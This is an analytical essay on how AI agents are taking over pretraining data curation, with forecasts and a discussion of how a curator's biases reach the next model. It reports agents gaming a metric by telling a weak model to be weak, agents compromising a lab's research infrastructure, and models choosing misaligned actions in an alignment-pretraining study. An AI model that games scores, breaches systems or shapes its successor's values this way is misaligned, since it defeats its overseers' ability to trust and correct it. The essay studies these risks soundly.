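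The system could also improve its own instructions. A second loop used the agent's failures to edit its prompts and kept edits that raised the share of acceptable questions on 25 validation papers. Over 233 attempts, that share rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. The reported gain seems to have been measured on the same papers used to choose the edits, so it is probably somewhat inflated. It also doesn't show how much a model learns from the questions.

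Some agents took a shortcut by changing the weak model's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap without improving the question. Kulikov and colleagues reduced this behavior by restricting what the agents could do, but they call the problem only partly solved. They also think that removing people from the process entirely is unlikely to be desirable.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests a similar skill by asking agents to turn existing tasks into ones that a target model solves at a set rate. In one example, the target model had solved the original task on all six attempts. The agent replaced a request to find and summarize one email with a decision that depended on ten of them.

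### An agent that writes the whole training set

In *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization* (Luo, Ru and colleagues, 2026), each agent received a description of a benchmark in science, code or finance and had to produce a complete fine-tuning set for an 8-billion-parameter student model. The agent had to write a program that prompted a fixed teacher model to generate the examples, and couldn't write them itself. It was limited to 50,000 teacher calls in total.

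The agent drafts a program, debugs it if it crashes, and repairs the output if fewer than 1,000 valid examples remain. A fixed procedure then trains the student and returns its score on a public test set. The agent revises its best program so far, for up to 30 rounds. The final score comes from a hidden test set three times as large as the public one.

With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the student's score rose by 57.29% on average across the three subjects, compared with 40.73% when GPT-5.2 had to deliver its data in one pass. These gains are relative, so a student that went from 20% of answers right to 31% would have gained 55%.

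For several agents, real material mattered more than the loop. Luo and colleagues also ran the experiment with 1,000 real questions, without answers, for the agents to start from. This did not help GPT-5.2, whose gain was 56.01%, but it raised the gains of the other five models by 8 to 33 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's gain rose from 40.44% to 73.26%, the best average in the study.

A comparison with human work points the same way. Data that people had selected from SciInstruct, an existing set of science problems, gave a gain of 84.95%. GPT-5.2's loop gave a gain of 76.76% when it started from nothing and 93.19% when it started from SciInstruct questions. Without real questions, the agent did worse than the human selection, even though the comparison favors it by using its best submission over all rounds.

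Repetition was the main weakness. Over the rounds, the data became more varied but hardly improved in quality, and progress usually leveled off after 8 to 15 rounds. The agent's questions were about as hard as the human ones but less diverse. In one failed run, the agent wrote code that used half of the budget on five narrow science topics, and the student got worse in other areas. In another, it used a simple text-matching rule to change numbers in programming problems, which broke the problems. A quick look at a sample would have caught both errors, but the agents did not reliably check their output.

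### What carries over to pretraining

Both systems produce data for specialized training, and the first obstacle to using them for pretraining is that they produce too little of it. Kulikov and colleagues started from more than 10,000 computer science papers and trained on 1,300 questions. Assuming 2,000 tokens per question, that is 2.6 million tokens. Beam's first stage of midtraining, which comes between pretraining and post-training, used 850 billion tokens, about 330,000 times as many.

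The second obstacle is that pretraining has no questions to grade. The nearest equivalent to comparing a weak and a strong model's answers would be to keep passages that a small model predicts badly and a large one predicts well. This would exclude random noise, which both predict badly, but it would require running the large model over every candidate passage, which cascades are designed to avoid.

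Some of the lessons should carry over anyway. Real sources help, agents will exploit any measure they can influence, and model-written data tends to repeat itself. Repetition should be a bigger problem in a corpus of trillions of tokens than in a set of 1,000 examples.

Beam's midtraining is an example at an intermediate scale. It used 850 billion tokens, equal to 3.6% of the 23.8 trillion used in pretraining. About 10% was good pretraining text, kept so that the model wouldn't forget it. The rest was new, with coding making up 45% of the total, science and technical material 30%, and general knowledge 15%. The pipelines began with real documents, which Reflection describes as licensed, and passed them through generation, verification and repair.

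The transformations went beyond paraphrasing. The pipeline could turn a derivation from a research paper into a problem by supplying the necessary context and withholding the result. For command-line questions, a model rewrote a thread from an online community and then answered the question without seeing the accepted answer. Another check compared the two answers and kept correct ones even if they used a different method.

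Executable tasks allowed stricter checks. Each task had to start from a valid state, fail if no action was taken, and pass after the reference solution ran. Requiring failure without any action catches tests that would accept anything. For problems with a computed answer, Reflection also measured how often its current model succeeded and kept those near the limit of the model's ability. It checked problems with very low success rates for ambiguous wording rather than keeping them just because they were difficult.

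Reflection used several open models for different jobs so that no single model's quirks would dominate. It arranged subjects in a graph linked to the source documents, which showed where coverage was thin. To test a new dataset, it trained small proxy models with half their tokens from the previous mixture and half from the new source. People designed these pipelines and picked the benchmarks, so the work is closer to degree 3 than to an agent running its own search.

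### Data from programs alone

Every method so far depends on text that people wrote at some point. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* trains on no human-written text. Two small models, a generator and a learner, start from random parameters. The generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict the output one byte at a time.

The programs use a minimal language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. The language can in principle express any computation, and every string of instructions runs without an error. But most programs print nothing worth learning, so the generator needs a reward for producing useful ones.

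The researchers first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict. That fails because random bytes are as hard as anything can be and contain nothing to learn. They rewarded progress instead:

r = | ∇ℓ(y; θ_now) · P(θ_past − θ_now) |

Here y is a program's output, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the learner's loss on it. The learner's current parameters are θ_now, and θ_past are its parameters from half as many rounds in, so at round 1,000 they come from round 500. P rescales each parameter by the size of the optimizer's steps. The reward is high when learning from this output would move the parameters strongly in the direction they have moved since θ_past.

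If the learner has mastered a pattern, the gradient is close to zero and so is the reward. Random bytes produce a large gradient, but it points in no consistent direction, so it lines up poorly with the path. The programs that score well have structure the learner has partly learned.

The researchers measured transfer by testing the learner on real data it had not been trained on. The table gives bits per byte for learners with 1 million parameters. Uniform guessing would score 8.

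| Test data | Trained on random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Self-play taught the learner some skills that transferred. The learner could use patterns within a passage, such as repetition, to predict what came next. After enough examples, larger versions could also reverse strings and look up pairs in a list with nearly perfect accuracy. Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that print Fibonacci-like sequences, while 164 million randomly drawn programs contained none.

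The learner is still very far from a useful language model. At 5.34 bits per byte, it typically gives the correct next byte a probability of about 1 in 40. The 125-million-parameter models of Meng and colleagues reached about 0.95 bits per byte, or roughly 1 in 2, on a different sample of web text. Predicting from the frequency of each character in English would give a loss of about 4.5 bits per byte. Training on data from randomly generated grammars, a much simpler method, also gave better results than self-play on text and code, though self-play did better on images, music and speech.

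More compute lowers the loss on web text slowly. The researchers fitted a curve in which the part of the loss above a fixed floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.123, so halving that part would take about 280 times as much compute. Ordinary pretraining has similar exponents but a lower floor, because its data contains facts. A program would print that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 only by accident, and the learner would have no reason to believe it. The researchers accept this limit and don't propose self-play as a replacement for natural data.

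Self-play might be more useful as a warm-up. A 24-million-parameter model that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio to finish training, compared with 496 million from a random start. It also learned faster on images and web text, though this advantage had shrunk considerably by the end. These savings exclude the self-play, which ran for up to 34 billion tokens. If the starting model used all 34 billion, a developer would have to reuse that model about 200 times on tasks like the audio one to save as many tokens as self-play used.

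People also made more of the choices than "zero data" suggests. They tried several rewards at small scale, added the shortcuts to the language, and tuned the training settings using the loss on real web text and DNA. No model trained on this data, but the researchers used it to help choose which models to keep.

All of the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers trained them with self-play first and on natural data afterward. They suggest also testing whether self-play can still improve a model already trained on most of the web, which is what a developer running short of natural text would want to know.

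## Forecasting how much of curation will pass to models, and when

Whether models will curate their own pretraining data is too vague a question to forecast, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it has happened. Forecasting is easier when each claim covers one step of curation and one degree of automation, and can be checked on a given date.

### The flywheel of 2024

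When NVIDIA released Nemotron-CC in December 2024, Su and colleagues wrote that they wanted to move from fixed rules to a "learned flywheel". Better data would train better models, which would then improve the data by writing better synthetic text and judging quality better. Su and colleagues gave no dates, and some parts of this expectation have held up much better than others.

Learned components have largely taken over the filtering of web pages, as Su and colleagues expected. In their own pipeline, three classifiers scored each page, two of them trained on ratings from large language models, but people chose the text extractor, set the thresholds and wrote the prompts. They also found that the usual rules discarded 18% of the tokens that a learned classifier rated high quality, so they switched those rules off for high-scoring pages. ReScraper and Liang's cascade have since replaced both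 the extraction rules and the filters, though only small models have been trained on the results. Reflection still used filter rules alongside its classifier.

The whole feedback loop depends on better models making better data, and it is much less clear that they do. In the rewriting experiments of Niklaus and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter rewriter did no better than one with 1 billion. When Meng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash annotate documents for errors and reasoning, the agent's recipes improved by less than the noise. No public experiment seems to have swapped only the labeling model for a stronger one and measured the effect on the model trained afterward.

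The cycle of better models producing better training data also doesn't run automatically. The models that labeled or rewrote pages for Nemotron-CC all predate it, so none had trained on it. For each new round, people still have to pick a newer model, revise the prompts and pay for another pass over the web. Reflection came closest to automating the cycle when it used its current model's success rates to choose midtraining tasks.

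Su and colleagues were right about the tools but at least premature about the loop. Someone who had forecast only that "curation will become a learned flywheel" could call the forecast right or wrong today, depending on whether they judged it by the tools or the loop.

### How much better data has been worth

A strong reason to expect fast change is that better data has improved results more than better models have, at least in small experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one open training recipe (the architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one open corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

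At the largest compute budget, six years of better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold, or about 51% a year, and six years of better recipes improved it 3.7-fold, or about 24% a year. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding the effect of the corpus to the effect of the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. An agent can therefore search for better data with the model and training code frozen, as all the published loops do, and most of the improvements it finds should hold when the recipe changes.

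Patel and Han report an observation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in corpora look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different data and seeing which does better. If so, progress on data could speed up a lot once AI does more of the research.

The main weakness of this argument is that the experiments were small. The largest budget was 10¹⁹ operations, roughly enough to train a 300-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 50 million times as many operations. A run of 6 billion tokens doesn't exhaust even the 2019 corpus, which has about 9 billion, so the experiments don't capture what a model loses when a strict filter discards text.

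Patel and Han raise this problem themselves and suspect, as Mohri and colleagues do, that rough text harms large models less than small ones. They expect strict filtering at full scale to require dozens of passes through the remaining text. Developers now make the problem worse by training models on up to 100 times as much text as would be most efficient for training alone, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

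They also didn't test synthetic data. They expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic data can't extend a corpus without hurting the model, though they have no particular reason to think it can't.

Part of the 12-fold gain can't be repeated. The 2019 corpus contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 corpus came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text helps a model. An agent today would start with a corpus like the 2025 one. On ClimbMix, which NVIDIA had already cleaned, AutoData's agents barely beat a random sample. Any further large gains are more likely to come from rewriting, new sources and mixing than from more filtering.

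### What the labs report

OpenAI made the most specific promise, setting a goal in the fall of 2025 to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declares the goal met and defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics.

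The figures behind the claim show that people used agents heavily but still supervised them a lot. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided what to scale up.

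None of this contradicts the claim, since interns work under direction. This evidence places OpenAI's agents close to degree 4 for any task with a score, and well short of degree 5. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts were becoming automated with people still involved. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. About six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent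 gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The safety report probably addressed whether research as a whole had sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was describing how much AI now contributes to it. He was also describing a slightly later period, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18 and Argon was only one of them, but five weeks is very little time for a lab's way of working to change. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu stressed continued human oversight and didn't say the loop runs on its own.

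The 88% figure is also a poor measure of automation in curation. A person who typed one sentence of direction counts the same as a person who wrote half the code. In a degree 4 search, people choose the score, so a strict reader could count every line of the agent's code as steered.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and its researchers had unusual access to the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the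 previous one depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

At twice the old pace, the two years to the end of 2028 would bring as much progress as four years did before. At 1.1 times the old pace, they would bring a little over two years' worth, and at 2.9 times, nearly six. At the low end, agents would still be clumsy in places where people are now needed, while progress at the high end would probably remove most of the technical obstacles to degree 4.

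Forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal data to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

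### Silence about pretraining data

Very little of this is about pretraining data. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, whose "Build" category covers both code and datasets, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for data. Faisal lists generating training data among the jobs AI now helps with, but that seems to be his own explanation of recursive self-improvement, not something Kavukcuoglu said. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents control part of the compute used to develop the next Gemini models, but not what they use it for.

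METR saw Anthropic's pretraining metrics, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Data recipes are among the details developers would most want to hide, so the closed labs probably won't tell outsiders much about them.

At the remaining developers, which are open or semi-open (Reflection, Poolside, Yandex and Marin), people chose the sources and the benchmarks, and models did much of the scoring and rewriting. Agents very likely wrote some of the pipeline code too, since they now write code nearly everywhere. But writing the code for a filter that a person specified is still degree 3 or below, however good the code is.

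### Work without a score

In November, Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

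The faults Epoch found resemble those seen in the curation loops. The models reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts, much as the agents in Curation-Bench kept adjusting quotas in their first working policy. The models Epoch studied also struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem in any system that chooses training text.

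Unlike those tasks, curation often has an automatic score. An agent that tries 200 mixtures doesn't need to know which finding is key if the proxy runs rank the mixtures correctly. The Epoch results are therefore better evidence about the parts of curation that are hard to score, such as choosing benchmarks, deciding whether a proxy result will hold at a larger size, or noticing that a grader is broken. Hugging Face's agent did catch a broken grader, but only after three days.

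*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes the same divide as a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its authors expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will determine how fast its effects are felt. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), a workshop report on automating AI research, describes a similar disagreement among observers. Some take AI's growing part in the work as a sign that full automation is coming, and others see it as an ordinary extension of existing tools.

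The argument that organizations will slow automation is weaker for curation than for hospitals or courts. A few technically skilled people control the whole pretraining pipeline, and no customer or regulator has to approve a new filter, so they can adopt a better tool in a week. The argument is much stronger for collection, which involves licenses, contracts and lawsuits, and for the decision to commit to a full training run.

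### The price of a full-scale test

The main limit on automated curation is that nobody can try many data recipes at full training scale. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Marin's large run, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that takes 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about $3.5 million at the usual $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating AutoData's 200 tests at that size would cost about $700 million and take 50 years if they were run one after another. The largest current runs use roughly 200 times as much compute as Marin's, so one extra run at their scale would cost about as much as all 200 tests.

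Developers can get around this by running trials on a saved copy of a partly trained model, as Marin did for its cooldowns. Su and colleagues used such trials to sort web pages by usefulness. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% trained and, for each of 20 quality buckets, trained a copy on 50 billion more tokens, 34% of them from that bucket. They then grouped the buckets into five quality levels by average score on nine tasks. Together the 20 trials used 1 trillion tokens, as many as one of their standard training runs. Trials of the same relative length on Marin's model would cost about $170,000 each.

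Tests like these show what a kind of data adds late in training but reveal very little about its effect at the start. Proxy runs cover the start, but not at the size of the full run.

OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink, and data experiments will compete for it with everything else. Faster agents don't make a 90-day run finish sooner, but they can design better small tests and learn more from each one.

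People face the same limit, since they also predict what will happen at full scale from small runs, past experience and published results. The scarcity of full-scale tests slows improvement in curation whoever does it. It gives people an advantage only if they judge better from limited evidence, and Epoch's results suggest that they still do, though perhaps not for long.

Training a mid-sized model, with 10 billion active parameters, on 2 trillion tokens would cost about $170,000. A lab could therefore compare an agent's corpus with a human team's by training one model on each, for about $330,000 plus the cost of preparing the data. Many organizations could afford this, which makes it a good test to base a forecast on.

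### Claims with dates

The probabilities below are the author's judgement. Each claim is about a pretraining run of at least 10 trillion tokens, about the scale of the largest runs that developers now describe in detail. A claim counts as true once a developer's public report or an outside audit describes it happening at one or more developers. A choice counts as made by agents only if they made and revised it using training results, though people may approve it afterward.

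| Step, and degree reached | What a public account would have to show | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, degree 2 or 3 | Learned models extract the text of most web pages | End of 2027 | 75–90% |
| Scoring, degree 3 | A model following a specification, or small copies of it, makes all quality decisions on web pages, with no hand-written quality rules | End of 2027 | 65–80% |
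| Removing copies, degree 4 | An agent sets the similarity threshold | End of 2028 | 40–60% |
| Removing test questions, degree 4 | An agent compiles the list of benchmarks and writes the matching code | End of 2028 | 25–45% |
| Rewriting, degree 4 | An agent writes and revises the prompts for at least 1 trillion tokens | End of 2028 | 55–75% |
| Mixing, degree 4 | An agent defines the buckets, runs the proxies and sets the weights | End of 2028 | 55–75% |
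| Ordering, degree 4 | An agent decides during the run when to change the data | End of 2028 | 15–30% |
| Collection, degree 5 | An agent chooses most of the new sources, and people only sign for them | End of 2028 | 15–30% |

Extraction and scoring should pass to models first because the tools exist and are cheap. At Minhas and Nigam's price of $7,900 per billion pages, cleaning the 97 billion pages that Reflection had left after exact deduplication would cost about $770,000. The scoring claim is less likely because developers tend to keep a few old rules as a precaution, and a single remaining rule would make it false.

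Rewriting and mixing are the best candidates for degree 4. Rewriting results depend heavily on the prompt, and an agent could try hundreds of prompts, whereas Niklaus and colleagues tried twelve styles. Mixing already has a formula, a standard set of proxies and a score, so an agent mostly has to choose the buckets and decide when to distrust the formula.

Removing test questions is technically easy to hand over to models, but an agent that scores higher when a question slips through is a poor choice for the job, so sensible developers will keep that code frozen. The forecast for ordering is low because ordering is hard to test with small runs, and a mistake halfway through a three-month run is expensive. The forecast for collection is low mainly for legal reasons.

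Two further claims concern the whole pipeline. For these, the table gives separate probabilities for the public record and the truth, because the two could differ a lot.

| Claim | Public account by end of 2028 | True anywhere by end of 2028 | Public account by end of 2030 | True anywhere by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 4 for scoring, rewriting and mixing in the same run | 35–50% | 65–85% | 60–80% | 85–95% |
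| Degree 5: the system also chooses its own benchmarks, sources and compute budget | 1–4% | 4–10% | 5–12% | 12–30% |

The 65–85% for degree 4 comes from weighing two views of the next two years. If the trend Todd extended holds even approximately, some leading lab will almost certainly reach degree 4 by the end of 2028, with a probability of about 95%. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the pace, the chance is closer to even, but still about 55% because curation is unusually easy for an organization to change. Weighting the two views equally gives 75%. The chance of a public account is lower, since the labs most likely to get there first publish the least. But Hugging Face and Marin publish nearly everything, and Hugging Face has already run such a loop on a smaller scale.

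Degree 5 is unlikely for a different reason: developers would gain little from it. Agents may well be able to choose benchmarks and sources by 2028, but a few people can write down a goal and a budget in a few days. Giving agents a fixed share of the compute, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, is still degree 4 if people decide the size and purpose of that share. The figure for degree 5 rises by 2030 mostly because people might approve agents' proposed goals so routinely that approval is no longer a meaningful check. That would be hard to detect, and auditors might score the same pipeline differently.

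The author estimates a 50–70% chance that, by the end of 2028, a published comparison will show an agent's pretraining corpus beating a human team's. The comparison would have to train models with at least 10 billion active parameters, give both sides equal budgets, and use benchmarks that neither side used in its search. The agents are likely to be good enough, and the test is affordable, but researchers may skip the human side of the comparison, as Drugov and colleagues did.

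### What would change these estimates

A clean win for the agent in that comparison would change these estimates most, raising the chance of a public degree 4 run by the end of 2028 to perhaps 60–75%, because other developers would copy the method quickly. Two clean losses, with the agent's advantage shrinking as the models grow, would cut that chance to about 25%. Either result would be more informative if the agent started from raw web pages rather than a clean corpus like AutoData's.

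Mohri and colleagues found with small pools that rougher corpora work better. If evidence showed the same at large scale, searching for better filters would be less valuable. Mixing and rewriting would be less affected, and rewriting could even benefit, since developers would have a reason to salvage text they now discard.

Security incidents could delay the transfer of curation to models. On July 20, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. The GPUs assigned to Astra-class work in the affected category fell by a further 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that after an incident the strongest model might temporarily lose access to the curation loop and a weaker one would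 take over, delaying the transfer by weeks or months.

The share of code that AI writes and general benchmark scores are both weak indicators of how much curation has passed to models. AI-written code can implement a policy chosen by a person or by an agent. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmark scores may not reflect how much automation happens in practice. They propose tracking measures such as the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to things like compute instead of people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

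A lab could publish how many of the data changes in its last large training run began as an agent's proposal, and how many of the agents' proposals people rejected. These figures would be useful and would not give away the lab's recipe. If people reject a third of the proposals, they are still making decisions. A rejection rate near zero could mean either that the agents have become very good or that nobody is reading the proposals. The lab could tell which by adding a few deliberately bad proposals and checking whether people reject them.

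## How a curator's own traits can reach the model it trains

If models come to score, rewrite and mix most of a corpus, the next model will learn from text that carries their preferences. A curator can favor text that shifts what the next model learns, make the corpus a little less varied each time, and leave traces of a trait in unrelated text. Ordinary habits and biases can cause all of this, even if the curator is not trying to influence its successor.

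### Choosing what the next model reads

Filters had unintended biases before language models ran them. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of image filtering, reviews earlier findings that GPT-3's quality filter more often gave high scores to text from larger, wealthier and urban schools, and that C4's word blocklist more often removed pages that mention marginalized groups.

Such preferences can also change how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training data about AI. The first trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. The second trained on the same text after a blocklist removed the 9.3% of pretraining data that contained documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The last two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents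 in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then prompted each model to act as an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action.

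| Training text | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Picking at random would give 50%, so the model that read about badly behaved AI had no real preference, and the baseline had only a weak one. The strongest evidence is in the last row, where the effect held even for scenarios that no synthetic document had covered. Adding 1% good examples had a far larger effect than removing 9% of the corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that the good examples often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, while the filtered model had hardly read about such situations.

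The effect also survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with good examples picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The model with bad examples also did better than the baseline, so harmful text in pretraining doesn't necessarily make the post-trained model more misaligned. Timing mattered less than one might expect. Adding 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of training led to a misaligned action rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many were spread over the whole run.

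These models are small, each condition had only one training run, and a choice between two written options is a weak test of what an agent would do. Still, a curator could easily shift 1% of the mixture by accident. With 200 buckets, the average weight is 0.5%, so a regression could double or remove a bucket of AI news and science fiction without anyone noticing.

A search guided only by capability scores might even favor removing the helpful text. In these experiments, the models trained with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven benchmarks. Tice and colleagues couldn't measure how much of that difference was noise, but an agent told to raise those benchmarks would respond to it either way.

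### Preferring model-written text

A curator may also favor text that resembles its own. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama models judged pairs of summaries and scored their own higher, by an average of 0.258 for the smaller model and 0.238 for the larger one. Fine-tuning reduced this bias, most of all on human-written text. Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own research output to better human work, which suggests that newer models have the same problem.

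Training can make a model prefer model-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports this effect in Contriever, a model that ranks passages for search. After fine-tuning on human-written passages, Contriever strongly favored human text, with a score of +96.4. After fine-tuning on a model-written version of the same collection, it scored −49.7, a clear preference for model text.

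This suggests a loop in which a curator trained on synthetic text selects more of it and the next curator prefers it more strongly. No public experiment seems to have run the whole loop through pretraining, and one result counts against the simplest version. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, put human and model-written YouTube comments through standard pretraining filters. The filters kept more text from people and from a varied group of models than from a single model, probably because a single model repeats itself more. These filters were classifiers and fixed rules, though, and a large language model working from a specification might select differently.

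### Fingerprints

Curators leave recognizable marks on their datasets even when they follow nearly the same rules. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a 160-million-parameter classifier to tell apart C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which all come from Common Crawl and went through similar filtering. The classifier was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 versus FineWeb alone, it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

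Paraphrasing weakened the marks but didn't remove them. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased both corpora, accuracy on that pair fell from 87.4% to 83.2% with a prompt that kept the format, and to 66.0% with one that discouraged unnecessary formatting.

The corpora's distinguishing marks also carried over to models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three models, each pretrained on a single corpus, and ran it through a classifier trained only on the original corpora. The classifier identified the right corpus 89.15% of the time, compared with 89.76% on text from the corpora themselves. For models trained on known blends, the same method gave rough estimates of the proportions.

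Much of this is surface detail. DCLM's text extractor, for example, often puts a blank line between sentences, and a model easily learns to do the same. So the experiment shows that a curator's small choices reach the next model's output almost intact, but it is little evidence of how they affect the model's judgment. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) instead compared the words that models' late layers favored on 250 factual prompts. Models trained independently on identical data had an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.22 for models with no known connection. The resemblance appeared within the first 1% of training.

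### Losing rare text over generations

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "model collapse" for what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and the output becomes more and more uniform.

Rare words disappear partly by chance. If a word makes up a share p of a corpus and a model writes M new words, the new text will lack that word with probability (1 − p)^M. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) calculates that a word occurring once in 100,000 has about a 37% chance of vanishing in one generation of about 100,000 words. If it vanishes, a simple model that gives unseen words no probability can never bring it back.

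In an invented example, a corpus has a million pages, ten of them in a rare dialect. A model trains on it and writes a million new pages, the next model trains on those, and so on. The table gives the average number of dialect pages per million. In the last three rows, the model or the curator checking its output loses a fifth of the dialect pages each time, perhaps because they look like bad English.

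| How each new corpus is made | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Chance of none left after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only new text, copied faithfully | 10 | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| Only new text, a fifth lost each time | 8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 68% |
| New text added to all earlier text | 9 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0% |
| Original pages plus an equal amount of new text | 9 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 0% |

Chance alone is a threat only to very rare items. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that an item seen λ times in the original data survives k faithful generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). The ten dialect pages therefore have at least a 63% chance of surviving ten generations, and the actual chance in the example is 82%. With 1,000 dialect pages, loss by chance would be practically impossible. A biased curator is a bigger danger because removing a fifth of a category each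 generation shrinks it to about a tenth of its original size in ten generations, however common it was at the start.

The third row is the main reply to Shumailov and colleagues. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers add synthetic text to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term, adds that in the simplest model of the process, the number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Taken at face value, this means total collapse is almost no present threat for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

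Later work is less reassuring about damage short of total collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can still do worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In the example, keeping the original pages prevents the dialect from vanishing, but its share still falls by a third in ten generations.

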